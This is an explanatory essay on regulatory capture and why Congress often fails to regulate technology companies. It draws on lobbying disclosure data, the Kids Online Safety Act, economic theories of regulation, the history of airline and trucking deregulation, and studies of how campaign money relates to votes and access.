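# Industry lobbying and congressional inaction: what the evidence on regulatory capture shows about technology policy

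## What regulatory capture means and why inaction is hard to explain

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry intentionally steers law or regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars first used the idea mainly to explain how government agencies behaved, such as the commissions that supervised American railroads. Critics of the technology industry now also apply it to the US Congress, arguing that bills to regulate technology companies fail because the companies lobby and donate. Lobbying clearly accompanies many legislative failures, but it is much harder to show that it causes them.

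The Kids Online Safety Act would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. A House committee approved a version that September, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposed the bill, while Microsoft and Snap supported it. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, fearing that platforms would suppress lawful speech, and House leaders voiced similar concerns. The bill's failure could be explained by corporate power, concerns about free speech, or a legislative process in which bills can stall at many stages.

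### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, through its own intent and action. Showing that firms benefit from a rule does not establish capture, because an agency may have written the rule for good reasons or by mistake. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, then show that policy shifted away from it and that deliberate industry action was strong enough to explain a good part of the shift.

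Scholars have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would lean toward the railroads' view as it aged. Writers have cited the letter as proof of capture ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. In another well-known case, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the broadcast spectrum. Moss and Carpenter recount in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, backed the decision, which makes it look less like a favour to established stations.

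In the older theory of capture, associated above all with the economist George Stigler in 1971, firms obtain regulation to keep competitors out, for instance through a licensing rule that bars newcomers from a trade. In corrosive capture, firms instead weaken, delay or prevent rules that would cost them money. Moss and Carpenter think this is probably now the more common kind, since so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and gives the regulated firms little to gain. The difference matters for technology because a large company may sincerely ask for a rule that only large companies can afford to obey. Knowing that a company lobbied on a bill is therefore not enough to tell which kind of capture, if either, it was attempting.

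Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Capture is weak when an industry has made a regulation less beneficial but the public is still better off with it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Both terms describe existing regulations, so it is not obvious how to apply them where there is no law.

That awkwardness comes from the target of the influence. When an industry lobbies an agency, researchers can compare the agency's conduct with a statute, and when it lobbies a legislature that is writing a law, they can examine drafts, amendments and votes. A legislature that does nothing may leave them very little to examine. *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (2016), a retrospective on Stigler's article, faults his theory for treating elected legislators and more independent agency officials as if they were the same, and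 for exaggerating business's control over either.

The Carpenter and Moss tests are hard to apply to inaction for two reasons. First, Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That is a sensible standard for judging an agency, but it is unavailable when Congress has passed nothing. Second, policy does not shift when a bill dies, because the law stays the same. Anyone alleging capture has to guess what law would have existed if the industry had not lobbied, and defend that guess. Carpenter and Moss also caution that loosening regulation is less likely to count as capture when elected lawmakers do it than when an agency does, because voters can judge lawmakers in repeated elections.

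### Lobbying, campaign money and disclosure

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers, their staff or officials to influence policy, along with the work that supports that contact. Campaign money is separate. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions and can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including corporate money, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

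The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes some lobbying visible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 a quarter.

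The guidance illustrates the threshold with an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue. Her company does not have to register if she contacts her congressman once, but it does if she contacts him again two months later.

Each quarter, lobbyists report their clients, the individuals who lobbied, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their income or expenses. The filings do not identify which members of Congress they contacted. They also do not record whether the client wanted a bill to pass or fail, which is a serious omission for the study of inaction.

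Other lobbying is not disclosed at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* describes shadow lobbying, in which people are paid to engage officials for clients without registering, and grassroots lobbying, in which groups try to move lawmakers by stirring up public opinion and which is generally unregulated. A trade association must disclose the name of an outside organisation that helps to pay for and direct its lobbying, but the House guidance treats a company that only pays dues as passive, so the association need not name it.

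Most of what lobbyists do file appears to be sound. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, used a sample of 101 quarterly reports to estimate that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. It also estimated that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government jobs, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and did not, or to check that the reports cover all lobbying. One US Attorney's office enforces the law, and in February 2026 it had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for the job, plus lawyers as needed. The office had received 12,391 referrals for missing reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists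 had filed the reports in about 46 percent of those cases.

Lobbyists must also report their political contributions twice a year. Federal Election Commission (FEC) rules cover bundling, in which a lobbyist collects other people's contributions and passes them on. In 2025, campaigns and parties had to report bundles above $23,300 from any one lobbyist.

### The totals

Reported federal lobbying totalled about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to both Bloomberg Government and LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a compilation of the official filings. LegiList's total rose 16 percent from 2024, after barely changing from year to year between 2010 and 2020, and it has counted another $4.33 billion so far in 2026. Any such total depends on how the compiler handles double counting, because organisations are supposed to report what they paid outside firms, and those firms report the same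 money as income. Adding everything together would give almost $6.2 billion for 2025, so for each organisation LegiList counts only the larger of its own reported spending and the income outside firms reported from it.

The technology industry's share of lobbying depends on which companies are counted. The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reports an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets that ranked pharmaceutical companies first in the second quarter of 2025, with $105.4 million. That was 38 percent more than the second-place electronics industry, which implies that electronics spent roughly $76 million. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) uses a much narrower count. It comes from Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, and reports that 11 large technology companies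 and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, up from $38 million a year earlier. The $38 million is about 1.4 percent of reported federal lobbying at the 2025 pace. Six of the companies paid for a total of 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

Meta spends more on lobbying than any other Big Tech company. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), nearly $6 million in the second by Issue One's count, and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). AI companies spend less, but their spending is growing faster. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the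 third quarter, 61 percent more than a year before.

POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same companies and months add up to about $4.4 million. Double-counting outside firms' fees, which the company totals already include, could produce such a gap.

Election spending is larger. Outside groups of every kind had spent nearly $2 billion on the 2026 elections by early October, according to *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* (McCreary, 2026). The campaign group Public Citizen attributes $737 million in midterm spending to corporations across all industries in *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026).

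### Why spending is poor evidence of influence

Comparing lobbying spending with legislative results can mislead, because companies have more reason to spend when a bill they oppose might pass. A company has no reason to lobby against a bill that has no chance, but it may hire every lobbyist it can find to fight one that is two votes short. A researcher who compared the two bills would see heavy spending on the one that nearly passed and none on the other, and could wrongly conclude that lobbying against bills helps them pass. The growth in AI lobbying is ambiguous for the same reason. POGO notes that it came while the industry faced criticism from both parties and a greater prospect of regulation, so the spending may reflect how threatened the companies felt as much as how powerful they were.

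Contributions raise a different problem because firms tend to give to lawmakers who already agree with them. A senator who takes a company's money and votes as it wants might have voted the same way without the money. Money and votes would therefore be strongly correlated even if no donation had ever changed a lawmaker's mind.

Industry influence can also keep a bill from being written. If a committee's staff drop an idea because they expect an industry to kill it, there is no vote or amendment to study, and perhaps no lobbying report either. The record would look the same if no one had been interested in the subject. Studies that begin from a list of introduced bills miss these cases, so they probably understate influence, while naive comparisons of donations and votes overstate it.

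Looking at who gained does little to explain inaction. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Failed bills have winners too, because whenever Congress declines to impose a cost, someone avoids it. Companies also differ in what they want. According to POGO, some AI companies favour more oversight, but lobbying totals combine their spending with that of their opponents.

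### Four explanations of inaction

Carpenter and Moss criticise an economist who inferred that large textile firms valued a workplace rule on cotton dust as a barrier to newcomers because the firms had stopped asking for changes to it. They reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, broad public support, or American institutions that make any change difficult. Much the same is true of a missing law, which has three main possible explanations besides industry pressure.

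One explanation for inaction is the design of the legislative process, in which a committee, either chamber, a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto can stop a bill. Another is that lawmakers may disagree about what a law should contain for reasons that did not come from companies. The last is low public priority, since legislative time is short and voters may care more about other issues. Each explanation implies a different pattern.

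| Explanation | Where the bill stops | Who opposes it | Similar bills elsewhere | When public attention rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pressure | Out of sight, before a recorded vote, or after quiet weakening | Mainly the firms that would bear the cost | Pass where the industry is weaker or less organised | The bill moves, or the industry turns to softening it |
| Design of Congress | At any veto point, often despite majority support | Perhaps only a few lawmakers in the right positions | Pass where fewer people can block them | Little changes without a very large majority or a must-pass bill to carry it |
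| Real disagreement | In talks over the text, or in a divided vote | Lawmakers and groups with no financial stake | Pass where one view dominates, with differing contents | Positions may harden |
| Low public priority | Early, for want of a hearing or floor time | Hardly anyone | Rare, except after a local scandal | The bill passes quickly |

Some of these tests distinguish between the explanations better than others. Where a bill stops is weak evidence on its own, because industry pressure and the design of Congress work together. A company that wants no new law needs to win at only one veto point. If bills the industry favours stall about as often as bills it opposes, the design of Congress explains much of the inaction. Comparing Congress with the states is more informative, though states also differ from Congress in their party balance, and companies lobby there too. A surge of public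 attention is a good test of the low-priority explanation but a less clear test of the others, because the scandal that causes it may also change what lawmakers sincerely think.

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, which makes it hard to believe that the bill was a low priority, at least for senators. The vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a senator with doubts can safely vote for a popular bill that the House is likely to stop. The bill then stalled in the House, where a few leaders controlled the schedule, as both industry pressure and the design of Congress would predict. Its opponents included civil libertarians with no commercial interest in the outcome.

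The bill has since returned, and Issue One alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes in the Senate negotiations to insert a clause giving the industry immunity from legal claims over child safety and privacy. Issue One is an adversary of the industry, and its allegation needs supporting documents. But the allegation identifies a company, a clause and a purpose, which is the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for and that spending totals lack. Even documents that confirmed it would not show whether House leaders would have called a vote in 2024 if the industry had not lobbied.

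## Why small groups with large stakes out-organise the public

Issue One's allegation against Meta is plausible in at least one respect, because a company can have far more at stake in a single clause of a bill than any one member of the public does. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it together, and that a few parties with a lot at stake can organise much more easily than millions of people who each stand to gain a little.

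### The arithmetic of organising

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each and give 200 million people $10 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. If a $50 million campaign would defeat the rule, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still be $150 million better off than under the rule. If the five firms split the cost equally, each would spend $10 million to save $200 million.

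The public could match that campaign with 25 cents a head, but no one person's 25 cents will decide whether the rule passes. If it does pass, everyone gets the $10, including people who gave nothing. Each person therefore does best by keeping the money and hoping others pay, which economists call free riding. Even learning about the rule is a poor use of time for many people, because an hour spent reading it is worth more than $10 to them. The economist Anthony Downs made this point about voters in 1957, and his followers call the result rational ignorance.

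Firms can free ride too, but when there are only five of them, they can easily see which one has not paid. An industry of thousands of small businesses is closer to the public's position. Olson thought that large groups mostly organise by offering members something they can get only by joining, such as insurance, and then lobby with part of the dues. Stigler (1971) noted in *The theory of economic regulation* that nobody had yet tested this idea.

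People also take part in politics when they have no economic reason to. In *Economic Regulation*, Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994) pointed out that individuals still gave most of the campaign money in the United States, and that groups such as the League of Women Voters have no obvious economic motive. Olson's argument therefore gives a reason to expect diffuse interests to organise less than their total stake would justify, but it does not follow that they never organise or that the better-organised side always wins.

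### What industries want from the state and how they pay

Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation. He observed that the state can coerce people, which even the largest company cannot do, and listed four things an industry might want from that power: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new competitors, legally enforced prices, and measures against substitutes for its product or in favour of goods that people buy with it. Butter producers, for instance, wanted the state to suppress margarine.

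A cash subsidy is less attractive to an industry than it looks, because it draws in newcomers who then share it. Stigler used this to explain American quotas on imported oil. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well, but refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner. Control over entry keeps newcomers out, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier to start since its creation in 1938.

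In return for these favours, an industry gives politicians what Stigler called "votes and resources", which include campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, while the many people who would have paid for the favours hardly notice the saving. Stigler concluded that politicians cannot stay in office by relying on the support of people who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards.

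He tested the theory on the truck weight limits that states had set by the early 1930s, when railroads were starting to lose freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. All three relationships were statistically significant. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

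His second test concerned occupational licensing, which keeps unlicensed competitors out of a trade. Stigler expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had many members and if they were concentrated in cities, where organising is easier. He admitted that the results were weak. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and when he pooled the occupations, only concentration in cities clearly mattered.

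Stigler also considered who might oppose occupational licensing. A barber's customers each lose too little to fight it, but an employer who hires many members of an occupation has good reason to keep their wages down. Consistent with this, members of licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones, and states with many livestock farmers were slower to license veterinarians. Stigler wrote that an organised opponent will "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation". He was writing about laws that industries want, but the remark applies equally to an industry that opposes a law.

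### Why capture is usually partial

Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Sam Peltzman proposed a less absolute theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model, a regulator sets the price that wins the most political support from producers and consumers combined.

In a simple version, suppose consumers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. This gain, called consumer surplus, is (100 − p)²/2. Let the regulator's support be profit plus w times consumer surplus, where w is how much support a dollar of consumer gain brings compared with a dollar of profit. The weight w is low when consumers are inattentive or badly organised.

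A small increase in the price p changes support at a rate of 120 − 2p − w(100 − p). Support is greatest where this rate is zero, at p = (120 − 100w)/(2 − w).

| Weight on consumers (w) | Price | Units sold | Industry profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

A regulator who gives consumers no weight sets the monopoly price of 60, and one who weighs them equally with the industry sets the price at cost, which is 20. Any weight in between produces partial capture. Even slight consumer influence moves the price below 60, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 costs the industry only 1 in profit and gains consumers 40.5, so a regulator who gives consumers even a thirtieth of the industry's weight will make that cut. Similarly, a regulator who favours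 the industry at all will raise the price above 20, since a price of 21 gives the industry 79 and costs consumers only slightly more.

Whether an industry welcomes regulation depends on its price beforehand. At w = 0.5, regulation raises a competitive industry's price from 20 to 46.7 but lowers a monopolist's from 60 to 46.7. Truckers and airlines, which would otherwise have had many competitors, therefore had reason to want a regulator, while an unregulated monopolist had reason to resist one.

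In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland found that state regulation had made almost no difference to electricity prices, which encouraged economists to doubt that regulators protected consumers. Peltzman reports in *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993), an essay for Chicago Booth Review, that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded a variable. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth, although the estimate is still too imprecise to be statistically significant.

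Stigler at first believed that regulation had little effect, and he resisted evidence that it did. The Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes Peltzman's recollection of showing Stigler dissertation results that federal deposit insurance had sharply reduced the number of new banks. Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler eventually gave way.

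### Competing groups and hidden information

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, counts his own model and one that Gary Becker published in 1983 as the theory's main developments. In Becker's model, groups on both sides spend money and effort on political pressure, and he paid particular attention to waste. In the example above, raising the price from 20 to 60 gives the industry 1,600 and costs consumers 2,400, so 800 is wasted. The waste grows with the size of the favour. Raising the price from 50 to 51 gives the industry only 19 and costs consumers 49.5. As the favour grows, the losers therefore have more reason to resist and the winners have less reason to push for more.

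Becker therefore expected competition between groups to hold back the most wasteful policies. In the five-firm example, killing the rule saves the firms $1 billion and costs the public $2 billion. Roughly, the firms can win only if they are more than twice as good as the public at turning each dollar at stake into political pressure. Free riding and rational ignorance make that easy to believe with five firms and 200 million citizens, but it is harder to believe when the firms disagree or a well-funded group already speaks for the public.

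Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) added the possibility that officials hide information from legislators. Suppose the product costs either 20 or 30 to make, only the firm knows which, and legislators send an agency to find out. If the agency's officials report a cost of 20, legislators set the price at 20. If the officials discover that the cost is 20 but keep quiet, legislators allow a price of 30 in case the cost is that high, and the firm earns 10 on each of the 70 units it sells. The firm would be willing to give the officials up to 700 for their silence, perhaps as well-paid jobs later.

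Legislators can respond by rewarding officials who disclose what they find, or by changing the rules so that the firm gains less from secrecy. In the model, an interest group has the most power when it benefits from keeping legislators ignorant. This claim is more specific than Stigler's because it depends on what an industry knows as well as how much it stands to lose.

### When diffuse interests win

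The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and benefits to fall on a few or on many. He argued that each combination produces its own kind of politics.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the beneficiaries, as happened with the 1966 car safety law |
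| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a small group gets a favour at everyone's expense, as with occupational licensing | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides, as with Social Security |

Stigler's examples are mostly client politics. The rule that would cost five firms $200 million each is an example of entrepreneurial politics, where the public has little chance according to Olson's logic. Wilson observed that such laws sometimes pass, usually because a politician, activist or journalist takes up the cause and makes people angry enough to care. This entrepreneur solves the free-rider problem by doing the organising personally, in return for votes, fame or the satisfaction of winning.

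Politicians are well placed to take up a neglected group's cause because they already have staff and free press coverage. But Joskow and colleagues say nobody can predict which group a politician will choose. They expected political entrepreneurs to succeed only when public discontent was high. A committee can usually block a bill it dislikes, and other members rarely think it worth the trouble to go around it.

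Senator Edward Kennedy's campaign against airline regulation shows how a policy entrepreneur may choose a target. He planned hearings in 1974 on how regulation raised the cost of living, and he chose airlines from dozens of possible industries. Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* repeats a Teamsters lobbyist's suggestion that Kennedy picked them because truckers had far more powerful defenders. The lobbyist had an interest in making his own union sound formidable, but if he was right, concentrated interests may shape even the campaigns against them by steering reformers toward weaker targets.

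### Objections to Stigler

In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese explain two criticisms they also make in *Capturing Regulatory Reality*: Stigler overstated business's power and failed to distinguish legislators from officials. Businesses often fight costly regulations and lose, which conflicts with Stigler's claim that regulation serves industry "as a rule", though he also wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants. The second criticism is more damaging to the theory as an explanation of Congress. Officials work under laws that legislators wrote, and the two groups answer to different people, so a theory that treats them alike cannot explain why one gives an industry what it wants and the other does not.

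Their most serious objection is that Stigler's evidence could also fit a legislature acting in the public interest. States with scattered populations would have longer rail journeys, and heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern that Stigler attributed to the railroads. Similarly, if licensing protects customers from incompetent practitioners, states acting in the public interest might license an occupation sooner where it had many members and customers, such as in large cities.

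The oddly specific rule in Texas and Louisiana is better evidence of capture here than a correlation across all the states. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road whether it serves one railroad station or two, so protecting railroads is by far the most likely reason for treating the two cases differently.

Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should infer a policy's purpose from its effects. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2021), a collection of essays, Carpenter argues that this is a logical mistake, because a neutral regulator can appear biased. Even a perfectly neutral drug regulator would have more data about older companies than about new ones. It would therefore be less uncertain about the older companies' products and might approve them faster, which an outsider could easily mistake for favouritism. Carpenter adds that established drug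 companies fiercely fought the 1938 and 1962 drug laws, even though those laws made it harder for new competitors to enter. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

### The industries that lost their protection

Congress soon passed laws that were a harder test of the theory. In the early 1970s it passed a series of laws on air and water pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, despite resistance from the affected industries. Then it began to dismantle regulation that protected industries from competition. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes and scheduled the CAB for closure. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 loosened control over trucking, which the Interstate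 Commerce Commission had regulated in much the same way.

The airline and trucking industries both had a great deal to lose from deregulation and were well organised. Most airlines, airport authorities and aircraft manufacturers opposed airline deregulation, according to the Transportation Research Board. According to the history website Bunk, the Teamsters union and the large trucking firms bitterly fought the 1980 law deregulating trucking, against an alliance that included Senator Edward Kennedy, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and an association of independent truckers. Most economists had wanted deregulation but had not expected it, because organised groups had a lot of money at stake and the benefits to consumers were thinly spread. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, called the airline case "flatly inconsistent" with Stigler's hypothesis. The leaders of the Civil Aeronautics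 Board had even campaigned to abolish their own agency, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which officials seek power.

Some of the deregulation does fit the theory. O'Reilly's *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* separates the railroads and air cargo companies, which wanted deregulation, from passenger airlines and trucking, which did not. Defenders of the theory can also argue that protection had become less valuable. The Hoover Institution cites a 1974 finding by George Douglas and James Miller that airlines, unable to compete on price, had competed by flying more half-empty planes until the extra profits were gone. That might explain a half-hearted defence of regulation, but the airlines fought hard, so they evidently thought it was still worth keeping.

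Levine preferred the older view that Congress tries to serve the public. He argued that Congress regulated airlines in 1938 because people distrusted markets during the Depression and the industry made a persuasive case, and that it reversed itself once the mistake became clear. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because economists published critical studies of trucking and airline regulation in 1959 and 1962, more than fifteen years before Congress acted on them.

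Peltzman saw part of the reversal himself, as he describes in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition among truckers and railroads. Truckers and Teamsters lobbied against the plan. The railroads and the companies that shipped freight stood to gain from it but did not actively lobby for it, which puzzled him because they were large organised interests too. The plan died after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that nearly every district had some truckers and a Teamsters local, and that his members were frightened of the vote.

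In 1975 President Ford made transport deregulation the top priority of his economic advisers. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's 1971 agenda. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which made falling freight prices politically valuable, and to the billions Congress was spending to cover the losses of bankrupt railroads. In his model, consumers' interests had gained weight and the existing arrangement had become expensive to maintain.

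Reformers also had an advantage that advocates of a new law often lack, because the CAB and the Interstate Commerce Commission already had legal authority over prices and entry. President Carter's appointees used it to relax the agencies' rules before Congress voted. The old system was breaking down by then, so members were no longer choosing between a familiar arrangement and an untried one. Officials cannot change policy ahead of Congress in this way if they have no statute to reinterpret.

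### Why a law might never arrive

Peltzman concedes in the same essay that economists still "lack a good theory of regulatory entry and exit". He thinks industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and that capture theory better describes what happens once an agency exists. Companies learn how to deal with the institutions they have, and any large change makes that knowledge worthless. This gives them a reason to defend the status quo even when they are unsure whether the alternative would be worse.

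Taken literally, his model cannot produce complete inaction on monopoly, the case where inaction would matter most. An unregulated monopolist charges 60, and a regulator who gives consumers even a little weight would set the price slightly lower. The model therefore predicts weak laws, but often we need to explain why there is no law at all.

The gap closes if passing any law uses up political support, say 50 units, because sponsors have to bargain with committee chairs, find time on the floor and give up other bills. At w = 0.1, the best available price is 57.9, and moving there from 60 gains only about 4 units of support, so no law passes. At w = 0.5, moving to 46.7 gains 133 units, and the law passes. Laws begin to pass at a weight of about 0.32, where the price drops abruptly from 60 to roughly 52.

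With that cost in place, public concern can triple, from w = 0.1 to w = 0.3, without any visible result. An industry can keep things as they are without winning the whole argument, by keeping the public's weight below the threshold or by raising the cost of passing a bill, perhaps by persuading one committee chair to refuse a hearing.

The cost of 50 could come from a filibuster, a crowded calendar or sincere disagreement over the text rather than from industry, and the unregulated price would still be 60.

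## What campaign money buys

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock noticed that companies did not behave as if campaign contributions bought political decisions, such as a committee chair's refusal to hold a hearing. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while the public spending and regulation supposedly at stake were worth hundreds of billions. If companies could have bought decisions that cheaply, they would normally have kept contributing more until the returns were no longer unusually high.

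*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) examines why industries give so little to campaigns compared with what they receive from government. Defence contractors and people associated with them, for example, gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

Sugar is the most extreme example. Thomas Stratmann estimated that $3,000 from the sugar industry's PACs made a lawmaker almost certain to vote its way on a 1985 farm bill amendment. The industry contributed about $192,000 and won by 267 to 146. He calculated that without the money it would have lost by 210 to 203. The win preserved a programme that later transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to sugar producers. But if votes cost $3,000 each, the soft-drink and confectionery makers who paid more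 for sugar because of the programme could have switched the 61 votes they needed for $183,000. Either they overlooked this opportunity or the votes could not be bought at that price.

Companies could legally have given far more than they did. The limit on PAC contributions to a congressional candidate was then $10,000 over a two-year election cycle, but only 4 percent of contributions were at or near it, and corporate PACs gave an average of about $1,400. Two-fifths of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

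Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, much like giving to charity. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections. Their gifts averaged about $115, too little for donors to expect a government favour in return. Even the 94 top executives in the study, from 12 large corporations, gave only about 0.05 percent of their annual pay, close to the share of national income spent on campaigns nationwide.

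However, executives do seem to give partly for business reasons. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2025), a review of the research, cites Edoardo Teso's finding that corporate directors and executives supply 19 percent of all federal campaign donations. Their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11 percent when the member joins a committee that matters to their company.

Bombardini and Trebbi also think the puzzle is smaller when researchers count more than contributions. They added up campaign money, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the votes a company can mobilise among its employees, and the value of its political connections. For S&P 500 companies in 2015 and 2016, the total averaged about $7 million, or 0.05 percent of revenue. That is tiny compared with what these companies spend on research or advertising, but similar in scale to a chief executive's pay.

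### Contributions and votes

Most researchers have looked for influence in roll-call votes, which Congress records under each member's name. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles that related these votes to PAC contributions. In three out of four instances, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make lawmakers less likely to vote as the donors wanted.

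They then ran their own test on the House from 1978 to 1994, using scores from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. In a simple comparison between members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs with a change of 6 points. Replacing a district's representative with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30 points.

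Even the small effects disappeared when each member was compared only with the same member in other years. A representative who received more corporate money than before did not become noticeably friendlier to business. This suggests that the differences in the simple comparison arose because businesses gave to people who already agreed with them.

This method could miss real influence. If donors give mostly to wavering lawmakers, the recipients will look less loyal than the donors' reliable allies, even if the money changes their votes. A lawmaker who gets the same amount and votes the same way every year also adds nothing to a comparison over time, though the money might be why the votes don't change.

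There is fairly good evidence that campaign contributions explain very little about how members of Congress vote in public. But roll calls leave out most inaction, because they cover only bills that reached a vote, and those tend to be the ones that party leaders and voters are watching.

### Who gets the meeting

Contributions might buy attention. Lawmakers and their senior staff have little time, and a company needs a meeting to explain why a bill would hurt it. But donors and lawmakers who agree with each other would probably meet anyway, so the fact that donors get more meetings doesn't show that their contributions bought them.

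Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, solved this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices all belonged to members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill, and everyone who planned to attend had given to political campaigns. The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. In each group, one randomly chosen office received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two received nearly the same email describing them as "local constituents".

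Identifying the visitors as donors got them meetings with more senior people, but not more meetings overall. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5 percent of cases when the office knew the visitors were donors, and 2.4 percent when it did not. Including other senior staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Differences that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. About 52 percent of the offices that knew the visitors were donors agreed to some kind of meeting, compared with 57 percent of the others.

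The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight of 64 offices offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, and three of 127 offered constituents such a meeting, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. But the email changed only a few words and did not claim that the visitors had given money to that member. A donor who gives a large cheque in person probably gets at least as much attention.

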